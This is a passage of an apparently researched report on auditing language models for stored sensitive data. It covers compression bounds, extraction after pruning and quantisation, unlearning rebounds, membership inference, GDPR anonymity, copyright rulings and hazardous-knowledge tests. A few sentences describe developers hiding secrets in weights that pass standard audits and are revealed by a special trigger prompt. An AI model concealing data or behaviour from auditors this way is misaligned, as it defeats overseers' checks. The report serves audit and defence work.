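The limit can rule out wholesale copying. Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving the base model unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) trained an adapter of 13.6 million weights for a language model with eight billion weights. At four bits per weight, such an adapter takes up 54.4 million bits. Suppose a hospital trained one on 378,035 of its notes, the number used in the family-practice study, and released it for a base model that had not been trained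 on those notes. If each note contained 333 bits that a good model of medical writing couldn't predict, the notes would contain 126 million such bits, and the adapter couldn't store even half of the notes in full. It would still have room for the nine-digit identifiers of 1.8 million people.

### How precise the count would have to be

At the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits. A 1% error in that count is 36 million bits, enough for about 1.2 million identifiers. To rule out a single identifier by subtracting everything else the model has learned, an auditor would have to get the count right to about one part in 120 million.

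Published capacity estimates are far less precise. Morris and colleagues give their averages to within 0.1 bits per weight, or about 3%, but their individual results for 16 small architectures in two number formats ranged from 2.86 to 4.23.

The size of a losslessly compressed file has no such error and is a valid limit for the released model. But lossless compression only shrinks a typical 16-bit weight to about 10.6 bits. For a model with a billion weights, the auditor could certify only that it contains at most 10.6 billion bits about its training data, enough for some 350 million identifiers.

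### What a loss tolerance can hide

Lossy compression gives much shorter descriptions because it discards whatever hardly changes the average loss. That can include a rare memorised record, so a short lossy description does not show that the original network stored nothing sensitive.

Suppose a model has memorised one patient's nine-digit identifier, and its training data contain a million records. If a compressor erases the identifier, so that the compressed model can only guess the digits, the loss on that record rises by 29.9 bits and the average loss rises by 0.00003 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits per record, the total loss may rise by 10,000 bits, so the compressor could erase about 334 such identifiers and stay within the tolerance.

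The auditor would then have a certificate for the compressed copy, while the hospital released the original with all 334 identifiers in it. DeMoss and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier complexity measure, which smooths and rounds an object before compressing it. They point out that the resulting file size isn't a bound on the complexity of the original object.

They also suggest setting the tolerance less arbitrarily, by choosing the compressed model that gives the shortest total description of the model and its training data. This doesn't help an auditor, because storing a random identifier in the weights takes at least 30 bits on average and shortens the description of the data by about 30 bits. Erasing the identifier therefore doesn't lengthen the total description on average, and the model with the shortest total could contain none of the memorised identifiers.

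An auditor could instead require the loss on each record to stay within the tolerance, but would need access to the records to check this. Alternatively, the hospital could release only the compressed copy, so that the certificate applies to the model people receive. That copy would still be far longer than 30 bits, so it could contain some patients' identifiers. A dishonest developer could also hide data in a model's weights without changing its ordinary behaviour.

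### Which predictions pruning damages

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) provides an early clue about whether compression removes memorised records in practice. The researchers trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet's test pictures only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but in 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. For about 10% of the pictures, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones.

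The researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 of the pictures. Of the pictures on which the networks' answer changed after pruning, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 44% required telling very similar classes apart, again compared with 9%. Pruning therefore did the most harm on unusual and ambiguous pictures, which resemble the training examples that Feldman and Zhang found networks had memorised.

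These were test pictures, however, so the study doesn't show that pruning erased any training record. The results for mild compression are also weaker than they look. At the study's 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would seem affected by chance alone, and rounding the weights to 16 bits seemed to affect 58.

### How much memorised text survives

Two studies measured extraction directly, using the Pythia language models. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) used published lists of 64-token passages that each model had memorised. A passage counted as extracted only if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the other 32 exactly under greedy decoding. At 8 bits per weight, the models still reproduced at least 97% of the passages they had reproduced at full precision. At 4 bits, the share fell to between 27% and 72% with the main quantisation method.

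In *Pruning as a Defense* (2025), Gupta, Waghela and colleagues removed the smallest weights from models with up to 12 billion weights and tested each model on 5,000 training passages. They pruned the smallest model by 10% or 15% and the largest by 35% or 45%. In the table, the rise in average loss is calculated from the perplexities reported in the two papers.

| Study | Model size | Compression | Share of memorised passages still reproduced | Rise in average loss, bits per token |
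|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasi | 160 million | 4-bit | 39% | 0.50 |
| Sasi | 410 million | 4-bit | 27% | 0.79 |
| Sasi | 1 billion | 4-bit | 72% | 0.06 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 160 million | Pruning | 18% | 0.26 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 410 million | Pruning | 35% | 0.45 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2.8 billion | Pruning | 32% | 0.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Pruning | 50% | 0.13 |
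| Gupta and colleagues | 12 billion | Pruning | 64% | 0.14 |

The compressed copies of the four largest models would have passed at a tolerance of 0.15 bits per token. Each copy still reproduced between 32% and 72% of the memorised passages but had lost the rest, so an auditor who examined only the copies would have underestimated how much the originals could reproduce.

A model may still store passages that fail the exact-match test, since greedy decoding can miss memorised text. The 4-bit version of Sasi's model with 410 million weights still got about the first 12 of the 32 tokens right on average, which could be enough to reveal a telephone number.

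The three model sizes tested don't establish Sasi's conclusion that more memorised text survives in larger models, because the surviving share fell from 39% to 27% before rising to 72%. The pruning results show a clearer rise, from 18% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest, even though the larger models lost a greater share of their weights. But the share dips slightly at 2.8 billion weights, and the measurements are noisy. Gupta and colleagues report that the same unpruned model, with 410 million weights, reproduced about 1.5% of passages in one set of tests and 0.5% in another.

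### Membership inference after compression

Moderate quantisation has little effect on membership inference. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied LiRA to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 37.7% of the training pictures at full precision and a similar share at 4 bits. With one quantisation method, the share fell to 22% at 2 bits. It was 0.3% when each weight could take only three values (about 1.58 bits), but the classifier's accuracy on new pictures then dropped from 70.2% to 62.4%.

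In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) tried eight membership tests on networks compressed by six methods. For most networks, compressing to 4 bits made little difference to the results. With the same kind of classifier and data as in the earlier study, one strong test was right 87% of the time at full precision. At 4 bits, it was right 81% to 87% of the time for five of the methods and 70% for the sixth. At 2 bits, most tests did little better than guessing, but the networks' accuracy fell by as much as 95%. Accuracy probably fell so far because Fu and colleagues also rounded the signals passing through the network, whereas Zhang, Qu and colleagues rounded only the weights.

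Pruning can shorten a network's description and yet make the network reveal more about its training data, if the developer retrains it afterwards to restore its accuracy. *GECKO* (2020) reports that pruning alone made membership inference less accurate, but that pruning followed by retraining made it more accurate than on the original network. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning a network in repeated rounds significantly increased memorisation.

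Publishing both the original and a compressed version of a model adds another risk. *CompLeak*, a study of compressed classifiers, found that someone who has both can more reliably infer whether a record was in the training data, according to the summary in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026).

### Quantising a model after unlearning

Compression can also bring back content that a developer has tried to remove. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with the four methods that included a step to preserve the model's other abilities, the models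 retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Quantising the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%, while quantising them to 8 bits changed little.

In one case, the researchers scored how closely a model's continuations matched the text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 99.8, and unlearning reduced this to 13.0. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3, so by this test the unlearning had worked. Quantising the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its score to 75.6.

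According to the researchers, this happens because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the model, and coarse rounding cancels the change. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Their 4-bit format then permits values 25 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 27, both round to 25, so the quantised weight is the same as it would be without unlearning. With 8 bits, the values are about 1.6 apart, so 30 rounds to 29.7 and 27 to 26.6. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

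Simple rounding uses only the weights, so it can't add any information about the novels. The unlearned model must have contained the passages all along, even though they hadn't appeared in its outputs. The smaller file made them easier to extract. Anyone who has the released weights can round them, so an auditor should run extraction tests on quantised versions of a model as well as on the released one.

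### How far the unlearning result generalises

Later work suggests the size of the rebound depends heavily on how the developer carries out the unlearning. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced much of it to a flaw in the training code that Zhang, Wang and colleagues had used. The code stored the weights in BF16 and rounded them after every training step. In that format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 to a weight of that size rounds back to the old value every time. By the end of unlearning, 83% of the weights hadn't changed. Nearly all the weights that had changed were close to zero, where some 4-bit methods erase small changes.

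To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan repeated the unlearning of news articles in Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and changed only the rounding. They used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random in a way that preserves small updates on average. An update of 0.00001 then moves a weight near 0.02 by one rounding step about 8% of the time.

| Length of unlearning | Rounding during unlearning | Text-match score before quantisation | Score after 4-bit quantisation |
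|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes | Ordinary | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Ten passes | Stochastic | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Stopped early | Ordinary | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| Stopped early | Stochastic | 10.8 | 12.8 |

A model that had never trained on the articles scored 20, so the scores near zero mean that ten passes of unlearning went too far. The runs that stopped early are a fairer comparison, and they show the same contrast when averaged over three random seeds. The rounding flaw doesn't explain everything, because cruder 4-bit methods still brought back some text after stochastic rounding. A model that shows no rebound may still contain the articles, since the test rules out only one way of recovering them.

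In single runs, Yuan and Yuan also found that larger training steps nearly removed the rebound with ordinary rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy that takes larger steps but changes only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. It largely prevented the rebound on the novels, but in one case the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

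The rebound also depends on how a developer releases the model. Khan and Sohel unlearned facts about invented authors by training an adapter. When they simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter alone, accuracy on these facts rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for one method and from 0.8% to 15.1% for another. When they merged the adapter into the base model and quantised it to a common 4-bit format, the facts didn't return. Their own remedy kept accuracy on the unlearned facts at 4.4% after 4-bit rounding, but accuracy on the facts the model was supposed to keep was only 4.5%, compared with about 52% for the simplest method.

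They also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their evidence is doubtful. Accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten was exactly zero at 8 bits for every method, including some that had failed to remove the facts and scored above 55% at 16 and 4 bits. Something in the 8-bit simulation probably stopped the models from answering at all.

Other comparisons found large differences between unlearning methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) used four scores to measure how much unlearned text from news articles and novels returned after 4-bit quantisation. All four scores rose for SimNPO, by 3 to 71 points, and all four fell for RMU. For the paper's own method, two scores rose, by 5 and 9 points, and two fell.

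Hazardous knowledge has so far returned less readily after quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports that after its unlearning method, models did about as well on a test of hazardous knowledge at 4 and 8 bits as they had before quantisation. Yuan and Yuan found no severe rebound on the cybersecurity part of the same test, even with the ordinary rounding that had brought back unlearned news articles. The model's accuracy was 34.0% before quantisation and 33.4% after.

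## What must be shown for personal data and for hazardous knowledge

Auditors who look for "stored sensitive data" may be asking different questions, and the question determines what they have to show and how much a bit count helps. The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the model can reveal something about a patient. A publisher may want to know whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book, and a government may want to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

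### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so it matters to the hospital whether its model counts as anonymous. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent in how they apply the GDPR.

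According to the EDPB, a model can absorb personal data into its parameters even if nobody designed it to give the data out. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

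Both probabilities must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low total or average isn't enough to show that a model is anonymous. Suppose a model has memorised a 33-bit telephone number from one of the 26,948 patients in the family-practice study and nothing from the others. It has stored an average of only 0.0012 bits per patient, but it isn't anonymous if someone can find out that patient's number.

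Very sensitive facts can also take very few bits to record. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, recording who has it takes about 0.011 bits per patient, the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. For all 26,948 patients, listed in a known order, that comes to about 307 bits, less than ten telephone numbers take.

The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may consider, some of which relates to description length. Regulators can ask whether the developer used methods that reduce overfitting, and how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters. They can also look for differential privacy and the results of simulated attacks. None of this evidence is conclusive. For example, passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

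For example, the secret that Che and colleagues hid from standard audits came out in response to a single special prompt. (Someone who wanted to hide a secret this way would have to control the training run. Adding documents to another developer's training data would not be enough.)

The hospital also carries the burden of proof. If a regulator can't confirm that the hospital's measures made the model anonymous, it may conclude that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

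### Comparing results with and without a patient's records

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted more general draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the text may still change.

Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link the data to other information about that person, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about that person. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis and may still be anonymous. Models usually have no separate records to isolate or link, so the main concern is inference.

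An inference about a patient is meaningful only if it could affect the patient's rights or interests, relies on the data under examination, and could not come from general knowledge or from data about the wider population. The EDPB describes three ways to check whether it relies on the patient's data:

1. Trace how the inference arises.
2. If that is impossible, repeat the process without the person's records and see whether the inference still works.
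3. If the original data no longer exist, show that general knowledge would have been enough to draw the inference.

The second check is close to counterfactual memorisation, but it removes all of a person's records from the training data together. Under this check, the depression diagnoses that Stibbe and colleagues' model produced would not count as evidence of memorisation, because the model produced them about as often for patients who were not in its training data.

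The draft also treats membership inference as a possible disclosure. In the EDPB's example, learning that Alex's data were included in a dataset about a rowing club reveals that Alex is a member. If a hospital trained a model only on notes from its HIV clinic, anyone who could tell that a patient's notes were in the training data would learn the patient's diagnosis without extracting any text.

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who has them. The EDPB points out that partners, friends and colleagues may know things that help to identify someone. A relative might know every detail in Ronaghi and colleagues' most successful prompt, and could try it if the hospital published its model. If only a few researchers with no knowledge of the patients could use the model, it might be anonymous for them, even though the weights and their description length would be the same as in the published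 model.

An attack on just one person can defeat a claim of anonymity, but only if the attacker has good reason to trust the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in an organisation. Only one of the inferences is reliable, and there is no way to tell which, so the EDPB doesn't count the attack as effective. A model that gives a telephone number the same probability as each of a million decoys might count as anonymous for the same reason, even though it uses some of its bits to store the number.

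The GDPR may also change, because the EU is negotiating a reform called the Digital Omnibus. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### What it means for weights to contain a work

In copyright law, it matters whether the weights themselves count as a copy. If they do, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody uses it to generate the work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) discusses two courts that reached opposite results in November 2025.

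In Germany, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled that both memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The lyrics were present only as probability values spread across many parameters, but the court considered that irrelevant. The law firm CMS explains that it was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics when prompted. The decision is under appeal.

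In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to a passage Lemley and Cooper quote from the judgment, the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and a single image has only a limited effect on them. In November 2026 Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

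The rulings concern different models, evidence and national laws, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But the observation about single images describes a typical image, as does any argument from file size. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is 8 to 16 bits per image, far too few to store them all. The file could still hold some images in detail, and researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion.

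Language models also memorise some works much more thoroughly than others. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which a short passage from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* led Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the whole book, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure failed with the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, even though the model's weights, and therefore its description length, were the same.

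The experiment also shows why the ratio of training data to parameters is weak evidence. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for every weight. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, the model has a capacity of less than 0.02 bits per training token, yet it could reproduce a 304-page novel. (Lemley and Cooper warn against applying the estimate to commercial models, because it comes from small models trained under very specific conditions.)

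American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorised. The US Copyright Act requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. A compressed photograph meets this requirement even if some detail is missing, because the file produces the same picture every time. A language model's weights are just as stable, but the same prompt may produce a memorised passage on one attempt and different text on the next.

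Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They find this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. (Lemley previously represented AI companies, including Stability AI, in some of the American cases that the article discusses.)

Under this approach, weights could hold a lot of information about a book without counting as a copy. In the earlier test of *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, much more of the book showed signs of memorisation than anyone was likely to extract word for word. All the memorised passages take up bits in the model, but a court might consider only those that are easy to extract. An auditor therefore needs to test the particular work and report how many attempts the extraction took.

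### Capability without recitation

With hazardous knowledge, the main question is what the model can do. A model that has learned from many technical texts may be able to answer a dangerous question whose answer appears in none of them. Extraction tests could miss this ability because they check whether the model reproduces training passages. A model might also reproduce a technical paper without being able to apply it.

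*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed with a harmless example that a model can infer a fact its developers left out of the training data. A language model was fine-tuned on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. It could then name the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although no fine-tuning document had identified it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

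Researchers test a model for hazardous knowledge by asking it questions instead of looking for copied text. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. To make the test safe to publish, they removed sensitive information and asked about related knowledge as a proxy. A high score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a model could help with an attack.

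Practical skill is harder to test because much of it never appears in textbooks. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models solve problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%.

A model that scores highly on written questions may not help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit,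 and current models are much stronger than those it tested.

### What filtering the training data achieved

If a model gets its hazardous knowledge from particular documents, removing them before training should reduce that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

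The researchers also found that models could answer some of the WMDP biology questions by exploiting clues in the answer options. They therefore added one version of the test without those questions and another that gave the model no answer options. An auditor who used only the original test could mistake skill at multiple-choice questions for hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. An audit should therefore test the model both on its own and with the documents and tools its users will have.

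Filtering has worked less well in some other experiments. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

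In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

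Description length can't replace these tests. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* have the same number of weights, so their uncompressed files are the same size. Even a good compressor might shrink both to the same length if the filtered model had learned equally complex material from other text. Much hazardous knowledge also overlaps with ordinary science, so the same bits may have both harmless and harmful uses.

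Donoway and colleagues' excess description length could be more useful. It counts the bits a model learns from fine-tuning that also help with new examples. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes two models on 1,000 hazardous questions with four options each, and both finish with a test loss of 1 bit per question, compared with 2 bits for guessing. The prequential code for the questions takes 1,200 bits with the first model and 1,900 with the second. Subtracting the final test loss, 1,000 bits over all the questions, gives excess description lengths of 200 and 900 bits. The first model had less to learn, which suggests that it already had most of the ability.

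The auditor would also have to check the final test loss, since a model that learned nothing from the questions would have an excess description length near zero too. This calculation measures what fine-tuning adds and doesn't require a description of the original model's weights.

| Kind of data | Fact to be shown | Test that bears on it | What a description length adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of personal records | Whether anyone is reasonably likely to obtain even one person's data | Extraction using what an attacker might know, and comparison with a model trained without that person's records | A limit on the total stored, which can rule out wholesale copying but not the storage of one person's data |
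| Presence in a sensitive dataset | Whether anyone can tell that a particular person's data were used | Membership inference with a low false positive rate | Nothing about a particular person |
| Copied works | Whether the model can produce a recognisable part of a particular work, and how easily | Extraction, checked against similar works that the model never saw | A limit on how much of the whole collection the model could hold, but not which works |
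| Hazardous knowledge | Whether the model can give dangerous help, including help that no training text contains | Expert-written questions, trials with people, and attempts to restore the ability through prompts or fine-tuning | Almost nothing if it counts the weights; excess description length may show whether fine-tuning taught the ability or only brought it out |

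## Comparing a model with a matched control

A model's total bit count covers everything it has learned, but an auditor might be able to cancel most of that by subtracting the bit count of a matched control, a model trained in the same way without the records in question. If both models learn medical vocabulary and the layout of a note equally well, the bits for these appear in both descriptions, and the difference in length should come mainly from the records.

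The design described here is a proposal, as no published study appears to have tried it with sensitive records. Two studies come close. David, Caillon and Allauzen (*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, 2026) counted the bits needed to describe what fine-tuning adds to a model, but they weren't looking for private data. Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) trained matched controls, but they counted the bits a model saves when encoding its training data, not the bits in its weights.

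### Why fine-tuned models suit the comparison

Both studies used LoRA, a common way to train an adapter. LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a change of rank 16 takes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the base model is public, the auditor only has to describe the adapter.

The records also take up a larger share of an adapter's capacity than of a full model's. Suppose 1,000 records each contain 30 secret bits, or 30,000 in total. At 3.6 bits per weight, that is 0.83% of the capacity of an adapter with one million weights, but only 0.00083% of the capacity of a model with one billion. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that models memorise more of each example when they train on fewer examples, so the test should work better on fine-tuning datasets, which are usually smaller.

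Cost is the other reason. Tan and colleagues' experiments took about 110 GPU hours in total, including training dozens of adapters. Pretraining even one extra copy of a large language model would be far too expensive for most audits.

### The design step by step

1. Fix the code, the loss tolerance and the data for measuring the loss before examining any model.
2. Decide what will replace the sensitive records in the controls' training data.
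3. Train several controls with the same base model, adapter shape, training method, learning rate, number of updates and volume of data. Change only the random seed.
4. Train further models with canaries that contain known amounts of random data, such as 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 bits, and measure how much each amount lengthens the description.
5. Compress every model by the same procedure, and subtract the controls' average length from that of the audited model.
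6. Set an alarm threshold, then report how often it flags fresh controls (the false-alarm rate) and models with canaries (the detection rate).

The choice of code can greatly change the result. David and colleagues compressed the same adapters with two codes, both at about one bit per weight. One code kept 86% of the adapters' improvement on mathematics problems, and the other kept 3%.

The behavioural rate is the size of the smallest file that keeps 90% of an adapter's improvement on held-out examples. This tolerance wouldn't suit the hospital's audit, because the compressor could discard patients' identifiers and still meet it. The hospital would have to measure the loss on its own training notes, with a strict tolerance. With 40,000 notes, a tolerance of one bit per note would let the compressor erase 40,000 bits, which is more than all the secrets contain together. With a tolerance of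 0.01 bits per note, the compressor could erase at most 400 bits, but it would also have to keep more of the weights' irrelevant digits.

Choosing the replacement data is harder. If the controls train on 1,000 other patients' records instead, they will memorise about as many bits about those patients, so the expected difference is zero even if the hospital's model has memorised every record. If the controls train on repeats of some of the remaining notes, their descriptions could be shorter even if the omitted notes contained nothing private. David and colleagues found that adapters trained on more distinct mathematics examples, with the same number of updates, needed more bits. The best replacement is probably the omitted notes with every secret changed to a fixed placeholder, but whoever prepares them has to know where the secrets are.

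Small mismatches in training could also hide the difference due to memorisation. David and colleagues' adapters for mathematics needed 1.03 bits per weight on one base model and 0.41 on a closely related one. For an adapter with a million weights, that gap is 620,000 bits, about 20 times the size of the secrets in the example. Training for 16 times as many updates on the same examples reduced the number of bits needed per weight. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased memorisation, even among models with the same training loss.

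The calibration in step 4 might fail completely. David and colleagues taught adapters 128 arbitrary associations, each with one of 16 possible labels, and varied the labelling rule so that the labels contained between 4 and 512 random bits in total. A prequential code ranked the datasets correctly by their information content, but the behavioural rate didn't simply rise with it. The amounts may have been too small to detect. A rank-16 adapter for a model with seven billion weights takes about 21 million bits when compressed to half a bit per weight, so 512 bits would be about 0.002% of the file. Before using the test on real records, an auditor would need to show that larger amounts lengthen the description predictably.

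### How many models the test would need

Suppose the sensitive records raise the measure by δ, and its standard deviation between training runs is σ. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> σ<sup>2</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> models.

With δ = 0.83 percentage points and σ = 0.9, *n* is 18.3, or 19 models with the records and 19 without. (Allowing for the fact that σ must be estimated adds about one model to each group.)

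The value of 0.9 is a placeholder. It comes from Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, who report a QuBD score of 95.51 ± 0.90 for one kind of network. They don't define the ± there, but elsewhere in the paper they report standard deviations over three random seeds, so 0.90 is probably one too. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.7, which corresponds to a range of 5 to about 720 models per group.

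The two percentages are also on different scales. The 0.83% is a share of the adapter's storage capacity, while the QuBD score is the irregularity of trained weights as a percentage of that of random weights. Filling 0.83% of the capacity wouldn't necessarily change the QuBD score by 0.83 points. The calculation shows how the required number of models depends on signal and noise, but it doesn't predict how many a real audit would need.

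Two other assumptions matter as much. The example uses a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, which comes from models trained from scratch, whereas Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight for LoRA adapters on a small language model. Readings for larger models were 2.0 to 2.5 bits and still rising when training stopped. A lower capacity makes the secrets a larger share of the total. On the other hand, the example assumes that the model stores every secret completely. When Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, an adapter stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a number that appeared once in the training set, even after three passes through the data. It stored 18.9 bits of a number that appeared four times.

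The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, which changes both the adapter's size and its capacity per weight. Every row uses σ = 0.9 points.

| Assumption | Difference, in percentage points | Models per group |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.83 | 19 |
| Capacity of 2 bits per weight | 1.5 | 6 |
| Only 17% of each secret stored, as for numbers that appeared once | 0.14 | about 630 |
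| Difference expressed as a share of a 16-bit weight file | 0.19 | about 360 |
| Adapter with 40 million weights and a capacity of 2 bits per weight | 0.04 | about 9,000 |

The last row gives the most realistic size for a language model in current use. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a seven-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights.

Training 19 models with the records and 19 without would show whether the hospital's *procedure* tends to store them, but the auditor of a single released model has only one measurement to compare with the controls. Training more controls doesn't reduce the random variation in that measurement. Even if the auditor knew the controls' average and spread exactly, a test that flags unusually long descriptions would detect the 30,000 bits only about 24% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 1.5% of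 the time at a 0.1% rate. The model would have to hold about 81,000 secret bits, or 2,700 complete records, for the test to detect them 80% of the time at the 5% rate.

Establishing a low false-alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution of description lengths would also take many controls. With 19 controls, the probability that the audited model has the longest description by chance is 1 in 20. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would require 999 controls.

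### What the same models could show with other tests

The 38 models in the example would be enough for a much more informative audit. With 19 models that trained on the records and 19 that did not, the hospital could measure the counterfactual memorisation of the group of records and see how much training on them raises the probability of each secret. It could also run a version of LiRA on the released model for each of the 1,000 records. None of this requires more training, and each score takes only one run of each model on the record, whereas measuring description length means compressing each model repeatedly and checking its loss every time.

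| Test | Models to train | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in description length | 38 in the example | Training data with and without the secrets | One number for the whole group of records |
| Counterfactual memorisation | The same 38 | The same data | A score for each secret |
| Canary audit | One, or a few to check for random variation | Permission to add records before training | A score for each canary |
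| Two-halves comparison | Two | The full training set | A score for every token |

A canary audit can test many secrets in one training run. In each run, Noor and colleagues compared 800 planted secrets with 1,000 similar values that the model had never seen, and they repeated most experiments with three random seeds. The two-halves comparison also works for small groups of secrets. In one of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random four-digit number that the model could learn only by memorising it. The model memorised these numbers almost perfectly while the average loss still looked healthy. Together, the numbers contain about 266 bits, less than 1% of the information in the secrets in the power calculation.

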